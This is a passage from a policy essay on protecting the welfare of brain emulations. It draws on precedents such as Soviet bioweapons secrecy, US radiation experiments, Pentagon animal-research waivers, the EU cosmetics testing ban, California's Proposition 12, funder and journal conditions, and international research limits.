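Openness seems clearly right for insects, because the models are crude, the scientific benefits are large, and the released files can't be recalled anyway. A compromise may work for mammals, because their wiring alone is less useful for emulation. Mineault points out that wiring drives much of a fly's behaviour, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. A faithful mouse model would therefore also need fitted values for synapse strengths, and a laboratory could publish the wiring while keeping those values on a controlled platform. Other scientists could still study the map, but someone who downloaded it would have only a poor emulation. The compromise would fail if modellers learned to infer synapse strengths from published images, as Kording and colleagues hope they will.

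It may be too late to set terms of access for fish brain maps. Januszewski and Jain say a fully proofread zebrafish map is on the way, and their team has released a preliminary dataset that combines wiring and neural activity from the same larva. Nobody has mapped a whole mouse brain, so the agencies that fund that work can still set the terms before it starts.

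## How states have treated ethical limits on strategic research

Hobbyists could evade an emulation welfare rule because inspectors would struggle to find them. A government writes the rule and employs the inspectors, so it can simply exempt itself, keep the work secret, deny that the subjects have moral status, or repeal the rule. Governments have done versions of all four in research on people and animals. Those cases are a guide to emulation only if some government would want emulations badly enough to do the same, and for most purposes trained AI would serve it better.

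### Exemption, denial and repeal

In December 2025 Congress barred the Pentagon from conducting or supporting painful research on domestic dogs and cats. The same section of the law allows a waiver for national security, according to AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note*, a summary for research universities. In April the House Rules Committee (2026) posted an amendment that would limit painful research by the Department of Agriculture, and even that amendment includes a national security waiver.

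American law generally forbids the Pentagon to pay for experiments on people without their informed consent, and it allows only a narrow waiver. The defence secretary can waive the rule only for a specific project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, and only if the research may directly benefit the subject. Copying that last condition into an emulation statute would rule out most painful runs, because few would benefit the emulation.

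The nearest legal example of denial is the American Animal Welfare Act's definition of an animal, which leaves out laboratory-bred mice and rats. Mice and rats made up 80 percent of the animals in the Pentagon projects that GAO, Congress's audit office, described in 1999. But the exclusion doesn't seem to have been meant to help the Pentagon, whose own rules cover all vertebrates. In a far grimmer case, the staff of Unit 731, a Japanese army unit that killed prisoners in biological weapons experiments until 1945, called the prisoners "logs".

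Harm would be easier to deny with emulations because officials could sincerely believe there was none. Nobody can prove that software suffers, and the Ohio and Missouri bills would declare AI non-sentient for reasons unrelated to the military.

The Pentagon has repealed an ethical limit on military animal research at least once. In 1983, after protests over a plan to shoot dogs on a Maryland firing range, it stopped the programme and permanently protected dogs and cats. It lifted its ban on shooting pigs and goats the next year, according to PETA's *Victory! No More Live Animals Will Be Shot in Military Trauma Training*. The Associated Press' *Animal Research Critics Pin Hopes on New Law for More Humane Care* (1986) reports that military doctors were again shooting pigs and goats to study wounds.

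A second reversal is less certain. PETA says the U.S. Army adopted a policy in 2020 that again allowed research that wounds dogs, cats, monkeys and marine animals with weapons, after banning it in 2005. The army's summary of the earlier regulation describes a ban on wounding animals for medical or surgical training, so it is unclear how much research the army had ever banned.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

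The best-known case of secrecy is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which broke the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion of the programme in late 1971, before the convention came into force. In April 1972 they signed the convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) told Congress that the programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under a nominally civilian organisation called Biopreparat. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents, and seven or eight plants were ready to make thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

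Western governments suspected some of this. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed scores of people in the city of Sverdlovsk, downwind of a military laboratory. American analysts reviewed satellite images and intercepts and found signs of an accident, including roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the site, according to the National Security Archive. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat. When the United States made its accusation in 1980, some allies and independent experts called the evidence thin, according to The Washington Post (1992). By 1992, President Yeltsin had admitted that military researchers caused the outbreak.

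One laboratory had already drawn suspicion. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, the full size of the Soviet bioweapons programme emerged only when senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. By then, the programme had been growing for about 18 years.

Exposure did not stop the programme quickly either. American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders about it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, and Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Yeltsin promised to abolish it in 1992, but left the officials who ran it in their posts. American and European programmes had more success by paying to convert the civilian sites to peaceful work, which also gave outsiders access to them. Three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners in 2014, and a commentary in Lawfare says that Russia's weapons programme continues.

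The evidence that fear of a rival drove the Soviet biological weapons programme is poor. American agencies had used a double agent to suggest that the United States was still running a covert programme after 1969, but Leitenberg interviewed Soviet officials and concluded that this deception did not affect the decision to break the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes that even the standard 900-page history could not settle what the weapons were for or whom they would have targeted. The case is strong evidence that a state can hide a large programme for a long time, but much weaker evidence about why a state would run one.

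An emulation programme would be easier to hide. A mouse emulation could run on two servers and could not leak into a city, so exposure would depend almost entirely on people revealing it. As an invented example, if each person who knows about a programme has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing it in any year, the chance that somebody reveals it within 18 years is about 83 percent with 100 such people and about 16 percent with ten.

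### The American radiation experiments

The radiation experiments are a closer parallel to emulation welfare, because the people they harmed were the subjects of the research. President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments in 1994 to investigate them. Its *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 experiments that the federal government sponsored between 1944 and 1974. Most involved small doses of radioactive tracers and probably did no physical harm. In the most notorious experiments, doctors injected plutonium into hospital patients who did not know what they were receiving.

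The government also studied uranium miners, whose work supplied the weapons programme, while failing to require ventilation that would have reduced their exposure to radon. At least several hundred of them died of lung cancer.

The Atomic Energy Commission, the Defense Department and the NIH all recognised early on that research needed subjects' consent, but the committee found little sign of consent rules or practices except for healthy subjects. In 1953 the defence secretary adopted a consent policy based on the Nuremberg Code, the standard that judges had applied to Nazi doctors. The memorandum was classified top secret, so many of the researchers who were supposed to follow the policy never saw it. A welfare standard for a secret emulation programme could fail in the same way if it were also classified.

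National security only partly explains this abuse. AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) reports that the committee thought researchers in the experiments closest to security work could have met the basic requirements of voluntary consent despite the need for security. Officials kept information secret partly because they feared embarrassment and lawsuits. In the 1940s and 1950s, doctors in ordinary hospitals also often used patients as subjects without telling them, so some of the abuse would have happened without a weapons programme. Calling research strategic seems to have protected careless work from scrutiny at least as often as strategic needs made harmful work necessary.

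A congressional subcommittee's 1986 report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, described many of the experiments but had little effect. In November 1993 the *Albuquerque Tribune* named several of the plutonium patients, and within weeks the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, had promised to open the records. The Cold War was over by then, which made it much easier for the government to be candid.

The government's response was fairly generous to the people it could identify. Clinton apologised, and the government settled with 16 of the 18 families in the plutonium case, according to the Clinton administration's *Building Public Trust*. Agencies were to propose rules to end waivers of consent in classified research. But for most of the experiments, the committee could find only fragments of data and could not identify the subjects. After a secret emulation programme, investigators would have no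 families or medical histories to work from, and they might have no evidence at all if the operators had deleted the models and logs.

### Limits that armed forces have accepted

Armed forces accept some limits on their use of animals. The US Coast Guard permanently ended training on live animals in 2018, and the Navy stopped its research on dogs and cats in May 2025, according to Smithsonian magazine. On 18 December 2025, President Trump signed a Pentagon-wide ban on painful dog and cat research, The Washington Times (2025) reported. The same act ends live-fire trauma training, in which instructors shot pigs and goats so medics could practise treating the wounds.

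These measures are modest in scope. Medics may still train on animals that instructors have stabbed or burned, and the military may still test weapons on animals, according to Associated Press' *US Military to Stop Shooting Pigs and Goats* (2025). Instructors and researchers are supposed to anaesthetise the animals first. The campaign group NAVS (2026) says the Pentagon took no substantive new steps to reduce animal research in the first half of 2026.

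The limits also cost little. White Coat Waste, another campaign group, found $57 million in Pentagon contracts involving dogs and cats, although the Washington Examiner's *Report shows $57 million in DOD funding for dog and cat experimentation* (2025) cautioned that some might no longer be active. The $57 million is 0.04 percent of the $145.7 billion that the act authorises for research, development and testing (House Armed Services Committee Democrats, 2025), and the contracts may run for several years. *Military Ends 'Painful' Experiments on Cats and Dogs*, published by MOAA, an association of military officers, quotes a PETA vice president as saying that the Coast Guard had already banned live-fire training on animals and the other armed forces had greatly reduced it. Simulators had made such training obsolete. Dogs and cats are also the laboratory animals that voters care about most.

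The strongest contrary example is President Nixon's 1969 decision to end the American offensive biological weapons programme. The United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972, before any treaty required it to. This was a much larger sacrifice than $57 million in contracts. But the country kept its nuclear weapons, and Nixon's advisers doubted that biological weapons added much to them. None of these cases clearly shows a military giving up something it believed it needed.

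A limit can also apply to an army at home but not abroad. British law generally forbids using live animals to practise surgical skills, so British military surgeons have trained in Denmark, where marksmen shoot anaesthetised pigs for them to treat. The British government openly allowed this. A ministry that could not run a painful emulation at home might similarly send staff to an ally's laboratory without needing to change the law.

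### Defence exemptions in European law

The European Union's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. A developer who sells the same system to civilian customers must follow the Act for those sales. The Act also exempts AI built and used solely for scientific research.

Neither exclusion removes any protection from emulations today, because the Act protects people from AI and has no rules on the treatment of AI itself. The exclusions would matter if legislators later added an emulation welfare rule to the Act, which might seem a convenient place for it. The rule would not cover research or defence laboratories, where distressing runs are most likely, unless its drafters also changed the Act's scope.

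The EU's animal research directive is a better model. It has no general exemption for defence, and its safeguard clauses allow exceptions on stated grounds:

- A member state may allow a procedure that causes severe, long-lasting pain that nobody can relieve, but only for exceptional and scientifically justifiable reasons.
- It may allow experiments on great apes to preserve the species or respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease.
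- It may allow some research on other primates that falls outside the usual medical purposes, if no other species would do.

In each case the state must immediately tell the European Commission and the other member states why it has acted. The Commission must then put the matter before a committee of member states within 30 days, and either authorise the exception for a fixed period or order the state to end it.

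A government might still argue that the directive doesn't cover a military laboratory, since the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states. That argument could fail, because the EU's highest court has held that invoking national security does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. The directive's larger weakness is that the Commission can review only the exceptions it hears about.

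### Whether any state treats emulation as strategic

No government appears to have named brain emulation as a strategic technology in a public plan or export control. Several have named related fields, and it is easy to mistake this for interest in emulation.

| Field | Aim | Official attention |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-computer interfaces | Read signals from a living brain, or stimulate it | China calls them a future industry; the United States has considered export controls |
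| Brain-inspired computing | Use ideas from brains to improve chips or AI | Named in China's 2021–2025 plan; US intelligence and defence agencies have funded it |
| Connectomics | Map a brain's wiring | Named in the same Chinese plan; NIH committed $150 million in 2023, mostly for mammals |
| Brain emulation | Run a model that copies a particular brain | No strategic plan or export control appears to name it |

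China's plan for 2021 to 2025 made brain science and brain-inspired research one of seven frontier fields, and listed the mapping of neural connections among its tasks. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the next plan put brain-computer interfaces alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. In 2024 Fudan University in Shanghai ran a human-scale simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons, but it did not follow any one person's wiring, so it was not an emulation. China clearly wants many of the capabilities that emulation would need, but its published reasons are medicine, industry and better AI, none of which requires a faithful copy of an individual brain.

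American export policy has come slightly closer to covering brain emulation. In 2018 the Commerce Department asked for comments on possible controls on emerging technologies, including brain-computer interfaces and "brain modelling", which it listed as an example under neural networks. In 2021 it restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, citing work that included "purported brain-control weaponry". These measures concern AI and devices that act on living people. American controls on advanced chips would probably do more to slow efforts to emulate a human brain in China, though that is not their purpose.

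The best evidence of strategic interest in brain maps comes from IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence services. It paid for much of the work on mapping a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex through a programme worth about $100 million. The programme aimed to find out how cortex computes so that engineers could build better machine learning systems. IARPA was interested in a running emulation of a mouse only as far as it helped explain this.

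The European Union came closest to funding emulation openly. Its Human Brain Project, which ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, first aimed to simulate a whole human brain but later concentrated on shared tools and data. EU rules limited its funding to civilian research, which suggests that the officials who funded it did not see it as a military asset.

Public documents can't rule out a secret programme, as the Soviet case shows. But the Soviet Union had been developing biological weapons since 1928, and other states had pursued them too. No comparable military demand for emulations is visible yet.

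### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can also pressure a supplier that attaches ethical conditions to its product. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. It later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). When talks failed, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their Pentagon work.

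Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. A federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August 2026. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

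Anthropic wanted these limits for the sake of people, so the dispute is only indirect evidence about welfare. Still, a company that licensed a mouse emulation to a defence laboratory and forbade painful runs would be in a similar position. Painful runs are currently lawful everywhere, so a customer that insisted on use for all lawful purposes would be insisting on them too. If a statute banned painful runs, they would no longer be covered. Companies that want to protect emulations therefore have a reason to prefer legislation to their own licence terms, at least when they sell to governments.

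### What a state would want an emulation for

The warning from past programmes applies to technologies that officials believed they could not replace. Whether officials come to see emulation that way depends on what it could do that trained AI can't.

States are unlikely to pursue brain emulation for ordinary work. A state that wanted more analysts or programmers would buy trained AI, which is far cheaper, so Shulman's prediction about rival states mostly doesn't apply for now.

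Weapons control is no better. A fly navigates in the dark or through clutter on very little power, an ability that would be valuable in a small drone that has lost its satellite signal. But engineers would need only the relevant circuits, so they could discard the rest of the brain, and they would have no need to run the model in distress.

Military medicine is a more plausible use in the next decade or two. Suppose a defence laboratory wants a painkiller that works on wounded soldiers without making them drowsy. A language model can suggest drugs, but an emulated mouse could show how each one changed activity across the brain. The laboratory would have to keep the emulation's pain systems intact to test the drugs. It could run thousands of trials from one saved state, and a welfare limit on painful runs would stop the project.

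A written exemption seems most likely here. Legislators gave the Pentagon a waiver for dogs, and they are unlikely to be stricter about software mice that might help injured troops. But the military advantage would be small, because the laboratory could continue to use live mice. A government that refused the exemption would lose some speed and perhaps some money. An emulation of the brain alone would also miss much of what a drug does to the rest of the body, and current models leave out most of the chemistry that drugs act on.

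Emulations would be hardest to replace with trained AI when the goal is to learn what a particular person knows. An emulation would in principle keep memories that the original person never wrote down. An intelligence service that obtained the preserved brain of an enemy weapons scientist could emulate it, interrogate the emulation, and restore it after each failed attempt. It could also question a thousand copies at once, using different threats. A state with this ability would have a strong reason to keep it secret and to deny that the copies were people.

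Fortunately, it is also the most remote use. The service would have to reach the body within minutes of death, spend trillions of dollars at today's prices to map the brain, and infer synapse strengths, which nobody can yet do. Spending on that scale would be hard to hide, though falling costs would eventually remove that obstacle.

Officials could also misjudge the technology. Historians still cannot say what the Soviet Union meant to do with its biological weapons, so a programme can grow large without a clear military purpose. A defence minister who heard that a company had uploaded a fly might reasonably worry that a rival would soon upload a more useful brain. Public, independent tests of the models' accuracy would help officials check that worry before a government exempted its own laboratories from welfare standards.

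## Rules that one state or funder can apply beyond its borders

A government can refuse to let companies sell in its market unless they met its welfare standard wherever they ran their emulations. Most companies that run emulations will need customers, though a defence laboratory can ignore foreign welfare rules because it sells nothing abroad. Research funders and journals can set similar conditions for scientists in other countries, and neither kind of rule requires a treaty.

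### When a large market raises standards elsewhere

In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", named after the state's strict limits on car exhaust. Carmakers built cleaner cars for California rather than give up such a large market, and other states then adopted the same limits. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the European Union influences the rest of the world similarly. Foreign governments sometimes adopt similar rules because companies that already meet a strict rule for export want their rivals at home to meet it too.

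The effect depends on a market that companies can't afford to leave. A rule about what people may buy is harder to escape than a rule about where work takes place, because a company can move its laboratory but not its customers. The United States accounts for nearly half of the world's spending on medicines and Europe for much of the rest, so a large drug company could hardly abandon either.

The effect also occurs only when production is expensive to split. Suppose meeting a standard costs c per unit, a company sells N units outside the strict market, and keeping two production lines costs F. Meeting the standard everywhere is cheaper only if F is greater than cN.

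Whether a company applies a strict market's welfare standard everywhere can depend on whether that costs less than running a separate operation for other markets, as two invented examples show. In the first, a drug company tests a painkiller on an emulated mouse. Treating the emulation well adds $2 million to the cost of the research, but a second research programme for less strict countries would cost $20 million, so the company runs one programme and meets the standard everywhere. In the second, a company rents out emulated mice and sells 900,000 runs a year outside the strict market. Good treatment adds $5 a run, so extending it to those runs would cost $4.5 million a year. A separate service costs $200,000, so the company splits its business, and the rule protects only the emulations that serve the strict market.

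A market-access rule works like the trade penalty in the standards game, except that companies bear the cost and no other government has to agree to the rule.

### Cosmetics tested on animals

The EU's cosmetics ban is the closest precedent, because nobody can tell from a lipstick how its maker tested it. The EU legislated for a sales ban in 1993 but postponed it. The European Commission gives these dates for the rules that eventually took effect:

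- In September 2004 the EU banned animal tests on finished cosmetics within its borders.
- In March 2009 it banned tests on ingredients too. It also banned the sale of cosmetics newly tested on animals for most health effects, wherever the tests took place.
- In March 2013 it extended the sales ban to the remaining effects, such as harm to reproduction.

When the last stage of the EU's ban on animal-tested cosmetics took effect, scientists still could not replace all the tests it covered. The European Commission's *Communication on the animal testing and marketing ban* (2013) explains that the Commission went ahead partly because earlier deadlines had sped up the search for alternatives. A deadline for emulations might likewise encourage companies to design experiments that work without causing distress.

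The Commission considers that a company breaks the EU ban on marketing animal-tested cosmetics by relying on new animal data to show that a cosmetic is safe, not by the testing itself. The EU's highest court took a similar view in 2016, according to Covington's *Highest EU court rules on ban to market cosmetics tested on animals* (2016). A company can therefore test a lipstick on rabbits for a foreign regulator and still sell it in Europe if it can prove the lipstick is safe without those results.

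Chemical safety law leaves a larger gap. Regulators can demand animal tests on an ingredient to protect the factory workers who handle it. In November 2023 an EU court ruled against Symrise, a German manufacturer that had challenged such demands for two cosmetic ingredients. CosmeticsDesign-Europe's *Toothless ban on animal testing for cosmetics virtually meaningless* (2023) reports campaigners' claims that the tests would use more than 5,500 animals and made the cosmetics ban "virtually meaningless". "Virtually meaningless" seems exaggerated, since companies still can't run new animal tests just to satisfy cosmetics law. But the conflict will probably last for years, because the European Commission published its *Roadmap towards phasing out animal testing for chemical safety assessments* (2026) only in June and plans a conference to review progress by 2029.

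An emulation standard could face the same conflict if one agency refused data from painful runs while another demanded those runs to spare live mice.

### Changes in Chinese cosmetics rules

China used to require animal tests on the cosmetics it imported. The campaign group HSI estimated that tests on the 9,317 ordinary imports approved in 2015 could have used up to 83,853 rabbits, assuming three tests per product and three rabbits per test. China waived the requirement for ordinary domestic products in 2014 and extended the waiver in May 2021 to ordinary imports whose makers supplied a safety assessment and a government certificate of good manufacturing practice. It still required tests for children's products and some others, according to Exponent (2021).

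In July 2026 China extended the exemption to perms, some hair dyes and most ordinary cosmetics with new ingredients. The regulator said this would cut research costs, follow international principles on animal testing and help Chinese brands expand abroad, according to CIRS Group's *Interpretation on matters concerning cosmetic registration and filing by China NMPA* (2026).

Bradford's theory would predict the hope of selling abroad. But European law doesn't bar a product just because it was tested on animals in China, so the pressure from the sales ban was weaker than it looks. *Animal-testing no longer mandatory in China for imported general-use cosmetics*, by the campaign group ActAsia, credits the 2021 change to years of work with the British government, the EU, companies and diplomats. The European ban probably helped, although nobody has measured how much.

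### California's pork law

Britain's ban on sow stalls did not cover imported pork. California's Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, applies to sales, so shops in California may not sell most fresh pork if the pig's mother lived in close confinement, wherever the farm was.

Pork producers challenged California's Proposition 12, but the US Supreme Court upheld it by five votes to four on 11 May 2023. The court held that a state may regulate what its shops sell, even if this has large effects on farms elsewhere, as long as it doesn't favour local producers. California began enforcing the pork rules that July but let shops sell existing stock until January 2024, according to the University of California's agriculture division (UC ANR). *The Regulatory Path of Proposition 12* (Sumner and Lee, 2024) found that the legal uncertainty had delayed the industry's investment. Emulation companies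 might also wait for the courts before changing how they work.

Lwin, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices*, measured the first two years of full enforcement, when Massachusetts had a similar law:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant share of US wholesale pork | 3.4% | 5.3% |
| California's share of US retail pork purchases | 8.5% | 7.1% |
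| California's average price compared with the rest of the US | 0.6% lower | 14.2% higher |

The law very likely caused most of the price rise, since the relative price of sausage, which is exempt, did not change. But producers converted only part of the industry. They supplied compliant pork to the states that required it and carried on as before elsewhere, like the company with two kinds of emulated mouse.

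The law still affected many animals. Lwin and colleagues estimate that at least 11.95 million compliant pigs went to slaughter in about 25 months. If a sow produces 23 such pigs a year, that implies about 250,000 sows, though some of the farms would have met the standard anyway.

Splitting the market was expensive for shoppers. The wholesale premium for compliant pork rose by 24 cents a pound, while the retail price gap in the two states widened by 71 cents. Lwin and colleagues call this comparison descriptive, so it can't show exactly who gained. Still, customers for well-treated emulations might also pay far more than the good treatment costs.

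The cost to farmers is disputed. Faunalytics' *Are Welfare Laws Reshaping U.S. Animal Product Production And Trade?* contrasts an industry estimate of $3,500 to $4,500 per sow with producers' reports of around $700. In 2026, pork producers were still asking Congress to intervene, according to Pork Business' *Prop 12 Impact*. The Supreme Court's decision would help a state that wanted to keep out products made with mistreated emulations, but Congress could override the state.

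### Seal products and public morals

A country that restricts imports for the sake of emulations could face a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The best precedent is the EU's 2009 ban on most seal products, which Canada and Norway challenged. In 2014 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban was "necessary to protect public morals", an exception that trade law allows.

The EU still lost part of the case, as the WTO's *EC* (2021) explains. The ban exempted products from Inuit and other indigenous hunts, but in practice this gave Greenland better access than Canada or Norway. The EU had not shown that it applied the exemption fairly, and it amended the rules in 2015. An emulation rule would be similarly vulnerable if it barred foreign products but let domestic companies sell the results of equally painful runs.

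Governments have considerable freedom to define their own public morals, but ASIL's *Sealing the Deal* points out that they can't invent a moral concern to disguise protectionism. Europe could point to its restrictions on products from some seal pups, which dated from 1983 (European Commission, 2023). No country has a comparable record on emulations. A government would have a much better case if it had already imposed the same standard on its own laboratories.

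The seal case concerned goods, whereas a company that rents out emulated mice sells a service. The WTO's agreement on services also has a public morals exception, so a similar defence should be available.

### What a market-access rule for emulations could bar

Legislators would have to decide which product to keep out. These are the main options:

| What the rule bars | Whom it affects | Main weakness |
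|---|---|---|
| The emulation itself | Companies that sell or license models | An owner can keep the model and sell only results |
| Paid runs and their results | Research services with customers in the market | Companies can run a separate service for other customers |
| A drug developed with mistreated emulations | Drug companies everywhere | Patients could lose a useful drug |
| Data from mistreated emulations in drug applications | Companies that seek approval | Companies can leave out exploratory runs |
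| The brain map | Laboratories that supply data | The map cannot suffer, and careful users need it too |

Barring the brain map would be the worst choice because it would penalise laboratories for what other people might do later. A ban on selling the emulation would be more useful, but it would not affect free downloads or companies that keep the model on their own servers.

Refusing data in drug applications seems the most promising option for the next decade or two. Drug companies must already submit their evidence to a regulator, and if the regulator refused a company's data, the company could repeat the work to the required welfare standard instead of abandoning the drug. Developing a drug separately for different markets is also expensive.

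The gap that the European court left in cosmetics law would be much larger for emulations. Suppose a company screens 10,000 possible painkillers in distressing runs, picks the best three, and tests those again under the standard. If it submits only the final tests, the regulator sees nothing wrong, even though nearly all the suffering happened during the screening. The rule should cover every run that contributed to the drug's development. EU law already requires a cosmetics company to keep a file listing any animal testing connected with a product's development, including tests by its suppliers and tests for foreign regulators. An emulation rule could require the same kind of file and let the regulator withdraw approval if the file is false.

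### How a seller could prove good treatment

Sellers of seal products prove the products' origin with documents from official bodies, including those the European Commission has recognised in Greenland and in Canada's Nunavut and Northwest Territories. A pork certifier can visit a farm, where the animals' housing is hard to change quickly, but an emulation's operator could show a certifier one well-treated emulated mouse while running a thousand others elsewhere.

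The operator could give the regulator the model's saved starting state, its software and a record of the inputs. If the software gives the same answer each time, the regulator could repeat the run and check that it produces the submitted result. A match would be good evidence of how the operator got that result, but it would not rule out other runs. Repeating a distressing run would also cause the distress again.

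Bills from computing providers would help a little. Suppose a company has paid for 100,000 processor-hours and its file accounts for 60,000. An emulated mouse that needs 16 processors could have run for 2,500 hours on the other 40,000, so the regulator should ask what the company did with them. The check would fail if the company had rented other processors under a subsidiary's name.

The government could at least put the burden of proof on the seller, so that a company without a complete file couldn't sell. This would favour large companies, which can afford the paperwork, over small laboratories that may treat their emulations just as well.

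### Conditions set by research funders

Several British funders already apply home standards to animal research abroad. *The use of animals outside of the UK*, from NC3Rs (the national centre for replacing, refining and reducing the use of animals in research), says that researchers funded by the main public funders, Wellcome and other medical charities must follow guidance that standards abroad should be consistent with Britain's. UKRI's *Involving animals in research* allows significant departures only in exceptional cases and with prior approval.

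The funders rely heavily on what applicants tell them. Applicants complete a checklist on housing and procedures and normally name someone at the overseas site. If a British institution is involved, its ethics committee is also expected to review the work. Where nobody can verify the animals' conditions, such as on subsistence farms, applicants answer as best they can.

The best evidence on enforcement comes from the United States. GAO's *Animal Use in Research* (2023) found that the NIH gave foreign institutions about $2.2 billion for animal research in fiscal years 2011 to 2021. The NIH required these institutions to meet welfare standards, but it monitored ongoing projects through the recipients' own annual reports, which it did not verify. GAO also noted that the NIH did not track work that recipients passed on to other laboratories abroad.

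The NIH has since started virtual visits. By July 2025 it had completed two to foreign institutions and planned three for that year. Even at five a year, it would need 40 years to visit the roughly 200 institutions that received money in the period GAO studied. GAO did not show that these laboratories treated animals badly, and most of the money went to countries with fairly strong laws. But a funder that rarely visits animal laboratories would need much better methods to detect mistreatment of emulations.

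Present funding conditions don't cover emulations. Wellcome's *Use of animals in research policy* applies to living vertebrates and cephalopods, and it tells applicants to consider alternatives to animals. An accurate emulated mouse would presumably count as an alternative, so the policy would encourage scientists to use one without limiting what they did to it. Wellcome could correct this by changing its definition of an animal, which would be much quicker than passing a law.

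A funder could also make its condition easier to enforce than existing ones by requiring grantees to run emulations on a controlled platform like UK Biobank's. It could then withhold the next payment from any grantee that ran them elsewhere.

### Conditions set by journals

Most biomedical journals ask authors to state that an ethics committee approved their experiments, whichever country they worked in. Scientists need publications to get jobs and grants, so the prospect of rejection may influence how they conduct later experiments.

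Transplant research shows how such a condition can fail. International transplant societies oppose publishing research that uses organs from executed prisoners. Rogers and colleagues (2019) examined 445 papers on transplants in China and found that 92.5 percent did not report whether the organs came from executed prisoners. Only 1 percent reported that the donors had consented, although 73 percent reported approval from an ethics committee. Many of those committees presumably considered the recipients but not the donors.

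An emulation paper could contain the same omission if its authors truthfully reported an ethical approval that covered killing the mouse but none of the runs. Journals would need to ask specifically about the runs, and could require authors to deposit the records with their code and data. Authors can also lie, as He Jiankui did with a forged approval, so journals would do better to check approvals with the committee directly, at least for experiments likely to cause distress.

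These conditions would mostly affect universities. A company that tests drugs on emulations may prefer to keep its results secret, and it would lose little if a journal refused them.

### Work that market rules cannot reach

Excluding products from a market would not affect an intelligence service that interrogated an emulated scientist, because the service would have no product to exclude. Nor would it affect hobbyists who share free models, or a company that privately used emulations to design an unrelated product. A government could try to bar that product too, but customs officers could not connect it with the emulations.

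Companies may also have enough customers elsewhere to avoid complying. If the EU adopted a standard and the United States did not, an American firm that rented out emulation runs could turn European customers away and keep most of its business. The standard would be much more effective for drugs, because few companies want to develop a medicine they cannot sell in Europe.

Poorer countries may object that they had no say in the rule. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026) criticises the EU for using market access to spread its rules without involving the people affected democratically or considering local conditions. ITIF is a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, but the objection doesn't depend on its politics. A laboratory in Kenya could lose European customers under a standard that no Kenyan had voted for, even if its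 emulations were no worse off than European ones.

The seal ban shows that exemptions may not solve this problem. The ban exempts Inuit hunts, but Canadian senators writing in EUobserver called its effects "disastrous" for communities on Canada's east coast and in Nunavut. According to *Regulatory fitness check of Regulation (EC) No 1007/2009* (Bricmont, 2024), campaigners credit the ban with sparing five million seals in Canada and say pelt prices have plummeted. If both accounts are broadly right, the fall in demand hurt exempt hunters as well as commercial ones.

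A market-access rule can exclude careful producers as well, if their country can't issue the required paperwork. When China exempted ordinary imported cosmetics from animal tests in 2021, neither the United States nor Canada had a national system for issuing the certificate it required, so many of their companies couldn't use the exemption, however safe their products were. Poorer countries would be even less likely to have an office that could certify emulations. A government that adopted such a rule could recognise independent certifiers and pay their fees on behalf of small foreign laboratories. It could also invite poorer countries to help write the standard, which would give them more reason to enforce it.

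## International agreements and how compliance could be checked

A government can impose a market-access rule alone, but the rule won't constrain a foreign army or a company with enough customers elsewhere. To limit what those armies and companies do, a government needs other states to agree, and rival states will probably want some way to check that the others are complying. No international agreement on emulation exists yet. Governments and scientists have tried to limit other kinds of biological research, with mixed results.

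### Earlier limits on research

| Limit | What it forbids | Who accepted it | How others could spot a breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day limit | Growing human embryos in a dish for longer | About a dozen countries in law, others in guidelines | Inspections in Britain; published papers elsewhere | No known breach; scientists' guidelines relaxed it in 2021 |
| UN declaration on human cloning, 2005 | Human cloning "incompatible with human dignity" | 84 states for, 34 against, 37 abstaining | No system for checking | Some opponents continued research cloning |
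| Proposed moratorium on germline editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | No worldwide agreement; many national bans | A child's DNA, or an insider | Three known births in China |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Developing, making or stockpiling such weapons | Nearly every state | No inspectors | The Soviet Union broke it in secret |

A British committee chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the 14-day limit on embryo research in 1984, and Parliament made it law in 1990. At about that age an embryo develops a faint line called the primitive streak, after which it rarely splits into twins. The limit is easy to apply because it only requires counting days. For three decades it also placed almost no restriction on scientists, since nobody could keep an embryo alive in a dish for that long.

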